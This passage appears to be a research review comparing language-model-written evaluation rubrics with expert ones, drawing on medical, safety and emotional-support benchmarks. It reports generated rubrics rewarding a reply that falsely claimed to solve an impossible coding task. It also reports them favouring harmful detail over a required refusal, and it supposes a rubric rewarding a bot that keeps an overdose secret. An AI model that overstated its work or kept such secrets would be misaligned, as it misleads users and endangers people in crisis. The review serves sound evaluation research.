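The physicians' positive criteria add up to 75 points. Suppose a reply covers transport (two criteria worth 10 each), warning signs (9) and the need for speed (9), but recommends steam from boiled herbs for a fever (−10). It scores 28/75, or 0.37. Some software, such as the package in *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), also raises negative totals to zero.

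Under this rubric, good advice about the umbilical cord offsets most of the penalty for dangerous advice about the baby's head. A clinic might prefer to fail any reply that contains a dangerous instruction, but simply adding up points can't express that rule.

Qwen3-14B's rubric also mistakenly assigns negative points to good behaviour. Under its last criterion in the table, a judge who followed the formula would penalise a reply for being careful. All five of the model's negative criteria have this fault, so a perfect reply would earn 17 points and lose 17. Across 300 questions, replies written by physicians averaged 0.37 under the physicians' rubrics and −0.04 under the model's. The reversed signs probably explain much of that difference, and an editor could correct them in minutes without making any value judgements.

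The physicians' rubric also has flaws. Four of its criteria, worth 37 of the 75 points, all reward some form of transfer to a better-equipped hospital. It also gives 7 points for saying that light pressure may help a slow labour, but deducts 10 for recommending light abdominal pressure to stimulate contractions.

### How closely the criteria match

Dhole and Agichtein measured resemblance by having a small model match each criterion to its closest counterpart on the other list and rate how similar the two were in meaning. On the 300 HealthBench questions, Qwen3-14B's rubrics scored 0.52 out of 1. The score rose to 0.57 with their own method, which first finds similar questions and shows the model the rubrics physicians wrote for them. On ResearchRubrics, a set of 101 research questions with human-written rubrics, the method raised the score from 0.51 to 0.58.

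The score of 0.57 is hard to judge because no second group of physicians wrote rubrics for the same questions. Two physicians might choose quite different criteria for the woman in labour and score no higher against each other. The method also uses criteria from the experts it is compared with, so it tests whether a model can extend physicians' criteria to a new question, not whether it could write criteria without theirs.

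A generated rubric's similarity to the physicians' rubric was also a poor guide to whether the two would score replies similarly. When Dhole and Agichtein trained the model with rewards that included similarity to the physicians' rubrics, similarity rose from 0.52 to 0.55, but the correlation between the scores from the two kinds of rubric fell from 0.43 to 0.33. Showing the model physicians' rubrics for similar questions raised the correlation to 0.55.

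The match looks much closer when the criteria are broad. *Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026) introduces GER-Eval, a test in which five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, wrote criteria for four existing datasets. It compares these criteria with the qualities that each dataset's creators had used. For the two datasets of chatbot replies, nearly nine in ten generated criteria had a human counterpart, averaged over models and prompts. In the paper's table, the average was about 68% for biomedical summaries and 55% for the other summaries, although the text describes the biomedical summaries as the weakest match.

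These criteria were general qualities such as coherence, fluency and empathy, and almost anyone asked what makes a good reply would list several of them. The psychiatrists and the model at the clinic would both list "safety", but no one could tell from that when the bot should give out the crisis number.

### Verdicts on difficult pairs

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of verdicts. It uses 1,147 pairs of chatbot replies from existing datasets in which people had already chosen the better reply. A judge model then chose between the replies without a rubric, with a rubric it had written, or with one written by people. Choosing at random would match the original choice half the time.

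| Judge model | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric | Gain from human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% | 26.7 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% | 27.1 points |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% | 28.3 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% | 27.3 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% | 22.1 points |

Zhang and colleagues write of a "27%" gap, by which they mean percentage points. In relative terms, DeepSeek's accuracy rose by 47%.

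The nine people who wrote the human rubrics included practitioners and doctoral candidates in computer science and related fields, and all had experience evaluating language models. Their expertise was relevant to the coding questions, about a quarter of the set, but less clearly relevant to the safety questions. For each task, two people drafted criteria without seeing the replies. A senior reviewer then merged the drafts, keeping the criteria they agreed on and removing anything subjective or inessential. Most of the finished rubrics had four to six yes-or-no criteria.

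The researchers also selected hard pairs. They kept those with complicated instructions, those in which the worse reply was much longer, better formatted or more confident, and those on which judge models had reasoned badly. This is why some models did worse than a coin toss without a rubric. The 27-point gap therefore comes from deliberately misleading cases and could be much smaller on the clinic's everyday messages.

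A control shows that the generated rubrics were a bigger problem than the judges applying them. On 100 of the pairs, two people agreed with the original choice 92% of the time when using the human rubrics, but only 61% of the time when using rubrics by Gemini. Generating more criteria didn't help much. Gemini 3 Flash stayed at about 57% with up to 32 sampled rubrics, but reached 75.4% with just two criteria drawn at random from a human rubric.

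Many of the generated rubrics did not question the user's request. One user asked for code to convert every database query from one language to another, which isn't feasible. The human rubric required the reply to admit this, while the generated one required particular software libraries. Under the generated rubric, the better reply, which explained the problem and offered a limited version, scored lower than one that falsely claimed to handle every query.

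The same fault is clearest in safety questions, which make up about 7% of the set. With their own rubrics, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 had accuracies mostly between 25% and 39% in choosing the better reply, compared with 89% to 95% with human rubrics. In one example, a user wanted a detailed description of a celebrity's headless body. The human rubric required a refusal, while the generated one required details of the neck. This pattern is a concern for a clinic because a rubric built from a distressed user's request to keep an overdose secret might reward the bot for promising to do so.

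In a third, less clear-cut example, someone asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. The human rubric required the reply to ask for the rate rather than calculate from a guess. The generated rubric checked the arithmetic, so a reply that assumed 3% scored higher. Many users would prefer an answer with a stated assumption they can correct later. Whether to ask first or answer first is partly a matter of taste, much like the clinic's choice between asking about danger and giving out the number.

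### Principles written for one situation

*SPRI* (Zhan, Azmat and colleagues, 2025) has a model write new principles for each message instead of using one general set. A second model scores the principles from 1 to 5 and suggests changes, and the first model revises them until the score reaches 4 or it has made four attempts. The first model then writes a reply guided by the principles and revises it in the same way.

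The test used 30 Reddit posts from people seeking emotional support. The models had to help each person see their situation differently, a technique called cognitive reappraisal. Clinical psychologists with doctorates wrote the principles used as the human standard. GPT-4 rated the replies, using a method that had correlated strongly with psychologists' ratings in earlier work. The figures below are averages over four models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B.

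| Guidance | Fit with the psychologists' principles (1–10) | Empathy (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| A simple request to help | 7.58 | 4.33 |
| Generated principles | 8.03 | 4.69 |
| Psychologists' principles | 8.43 | 4.34 |

Zhan and colleagues describe the generated principles as "on-par" with the experts'. They tested whether their method beat the weaker alternatives but set no non-inferiority margin for the comparison with the experts. On the first measure, how well a reply fits the psychologists' principles, the psychologists' principles did better with all four models, and the generated ones improved on a simple request by only about half as much. This measure favours the psychologists because they wrote the standard. Neither side wrote the standard for empathy, and there the generated principles did better on average.

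The generated principles also relied on expert input, because the model was given one of the psychologists' principles as an example. Without that example, the average fit fell to 7.69, barely above that of a simple request. This suggests that the model needed an example of the kind of guidance the psychologists had in mind, which a clinic could easily provide.

In the same paper, models wrote rubrics for 695 varied tasks, with three human-written examples for each type of task. Scores under these rubrics correlated with human ratings at 0.39 on average, compared with 0.46 for human-written rubrics and 0.35 for a general-purpose rubric.

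### Faults on both sides

These comparisons all treat the human criteria as correct. Qi, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *RIFT*, instead looked for faults in both human-written and generated rubrics. They used grounded theory, a method that builds categories from what people observe rather than from a fixed list. Three experts wrote open-ended critiques of a first batch of rubrics, and GPT-5.2 proposed categories from these critiques. The experts labelled the rubrics with those categories, noted anything that didn't fit, and revised the list together. They repeated this with three more batches, covering 85 rubrics in all, and stopped when they found no new faults.

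| Fault | Human-written | Generated |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective terms, such as "clear", with no explanation | 53% | 87% |
| Several requirements in one criterion | 26% | 60% |
| Facts to check, but no means of checking them | 42% | 47% |
| Wrong or needlessly strict requirement | 63% | 20% |
| Important requirement missing | 47% | 37% |
| Same requirement counted twice | 26% | 23% |
| Similar scores for good and bad replies | 21% | 40% |
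| High score possible without a good reply | 0% | 13% |

The human-written rubrics omitted important requirements about as often as the generated ones, and were much more likely to make a wrong or needlessly strict demand. The percentages appear to be based on 19 human-written and 30 generated rubrics. If so, the difference in missing requirements could easily be due to chance, but the difference in strictness probably isn't. The two kinds of rubric came from different datasets, though, so some of the differences may come from the tasks rather than from who wrote the rubrics. The experts agreed fairly well overall (average kappa 0.64), but less well on what counts as too strict.

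Statistics can help to remove weak criteria. *CalibratedRubric* (2026) uses item response theory, which test designers developed to find out which exam questions distinguish strong students from weak ones. In this model, the probability that a chatbot of ability θ meets criterion j is

P_j(θ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a_j(θ − b_j))).

The difficulty b_j is the ability at which a chatbot meets the criterion half the time. The discrimination a_j measures how sharply the criterion separates better chatbots from worse ones. The information it provides about a chatbot is

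I_j(θ) = a_j² P_j(θ)(1 − P_j(θ)).

With a_j set at 1, a criterion that chatbots meet half the time provides 0.25 units of information, while one they meet 98% of the time provides about 0.02. The method drops criteria on which every chatbot gets the same result and criteria that better chatbots fail more often than worse ones. It then picks a fixed number of the remaining criteria that together provide the most information over the range of abilities.

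Filtering out criteria that don't distinguish between chatbots makes sense for ranking them but could be dangerous for writing a value specification. If every bot currently refuses to name a lethal dose, the filter would remove the criterion requiring that refusal. The clinic still needs the criterion in case the next bot behaves differently.

The estimates of ability also come from the criteria themselves. If most criteria reward long, detailed replies, wordy chatbots will be rated as more able. Those chatbots may then fail a sensible criterion about being brief with someone in crisis, and the filter would discard the criterion because they failed it. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), which applies the same theory to search results, acknowledges that a rubric can pass every statistical check and still miss something that matters.

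### Applying the criteria

A comparison also depends on how the judge uses the rubric. The RAND report *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) tested five ways for a language model to grade answers, using four sets of answers that experts had graded. The sets covered essays, biology and attempts to make chatbots misbehave. The best method gave the judge the whole rubric in one prompt. It reduced the average error by 9 to 25 percentage points of the grading scale compared with baseline graders.

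Splitting the rubric into smaller criteria, having a model rewrite it, and having a model optimise the prompt all made grading less accurate. One cause was that the optimised prompts overfitted to synthetic training data. A generated rubric can therefore produce less accurate grades than a human one because it has more parts, even if its content is just as good. The simple method matched or beat a small group of non-experts in several cases. Dev and colleagues were testing how to apply rubrics rather than who should write them, so they did not have other experts write new ones.

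In GER-Eval, Siro and colleagues found that models scored fairly consistently with criteria they had written themselves, but agreed less with one another. When the models used human criteria, their scores correlated with human scores at about 0.8 to 0.9 for chatbot replies, but below 0.3 for biomedical summaries.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that a program could predict a judge's verdicts better than chance from the wording of the criteria, without seeing the replies. The wording may bias the judge, but a perfect judge's verdicts would also be predictable in this way, because some criteria are harder to meet than others and a program can tell which from their wording.

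### Has the gap narrowed?

In *RubricBench*, newer models did not reliably narrow the gap, which was 26.7 points for GPT-4o mini, 22.1 for Gemini 3 Pro, and 28.3 for GPT-5.1. The models in all these comparisons are now at least several months old, and much stronger ones exist.

Later work uses different measures, so its results can't be compared directly with the 27 points. *GenRubric* (August 2026) compared models including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 700 questions with expert-written rubrics in medicine, finance, law and research. It measured how similarly the generated and expert rubrics ranked a set of replies, which makes the expert rubric the standard, whereas RubricBench used people's own choices between replies.

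*Rubricon* (October 2026) introduces a method that writes a rubric and then refines it. Its rubrics for HealthBench averaged 23 criteria, compared with 15 for the physicians' rubrics. On the RubricBench pairs, the researchers counted only comparisons in which the two replies' scores differed by more than 0.10. That left 1,760 of 3,441 comparisons, so the rubric gave the two replies nearly equal scores about half the time. Accuracy on the comparisons they kept would probably overstate how well the method handles the full set.

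*The Coverage Selection Gap* (November 2026) offers the most promising explanation of the remaining gap. It had a model generate a large pool of criteria for legal tasks with hand-written rubrics, then select a usable subset. It concludes that models fall short in ranking criteria, not in generating them. This fits the RubricBench result that two human criteria were worth more than dozens of generated ones, and resembles the surgical study in which models endorsed nearly every item they saw. If this is right, psychiatrists could contribute most by choosing criteria from a model's long list.

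At least one result goes in the other direction. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), rubrics for scientific questions generated by an automated method won 70% of their head-to-head matches with other rubrics, compared with 28% for human-written rubrics and 40% for rubrics that a model wrote from memory.

### What a gap means

A model may do worse than the human standard because it misses things that matter, or because the people who wrote the standard share habits that others would reasonably reject.

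RubricBench offers fairly strong evidence that models miss things when they write criteria. Other people had chosen between the replies for earlier datasets before the nine annotators wrote any criteria, and the annotators did not see the replies. The annotators' personal quirks could not have produced 85% agreement with other people's choices. Almost anyone would also agree that a rubric is bad if it demands working code for an impossible task.

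But the annotators and the earlier raters could still share habits, such as preferring a question to a guess. Some of the scoring also assumes that the human rubric is complete. Zhang and colleagues call a generated criterion a "hallucination" if it matches nothing in the human rubric, and 54% to 76% of generated criteria met that definition. But their reviewers had removed criteria that seemed inessential or that only one annotator had proposed, so a sensible criterion could count as a hallucination because a reviewer had cut it.

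The question is more open for HealthBench. Physicians often disagreed about whether replies met given criteria, and they might well disagree more about which criteria to include. Their own replies earned only 37% of the available points under other physicians' rubrics, according to the small model that graded them. They may have written briefly, as busy doctors do, or had different priorities from the physicians who wrote the criteria. Either way, a low score under one physician's rubric doesn't show that another physician would find the reply poor.

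A second human rubric would help to separate the two explanations. Two RubricBench annotators independently drafted a rubric for each task, but the comparisons used only the merged version. If each draft alone had given about 80% accuracy, the models' 60% would clearly be a shortfall. If the drafts had also given about 60%, much of the human advantage would have come from merging two people's work.

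The clinic could run this test with two psychiatrists who separately write criteria for the same 100 messages. A third could then review the criteria that only one author included, without knowing who wrote them. The third psychiatrist should notice if the model's list leaves out what to do after an overdose, but if it leaves out only a reminder that the bot is not a doctor, the psychiatrists may not agree that anything is missing.
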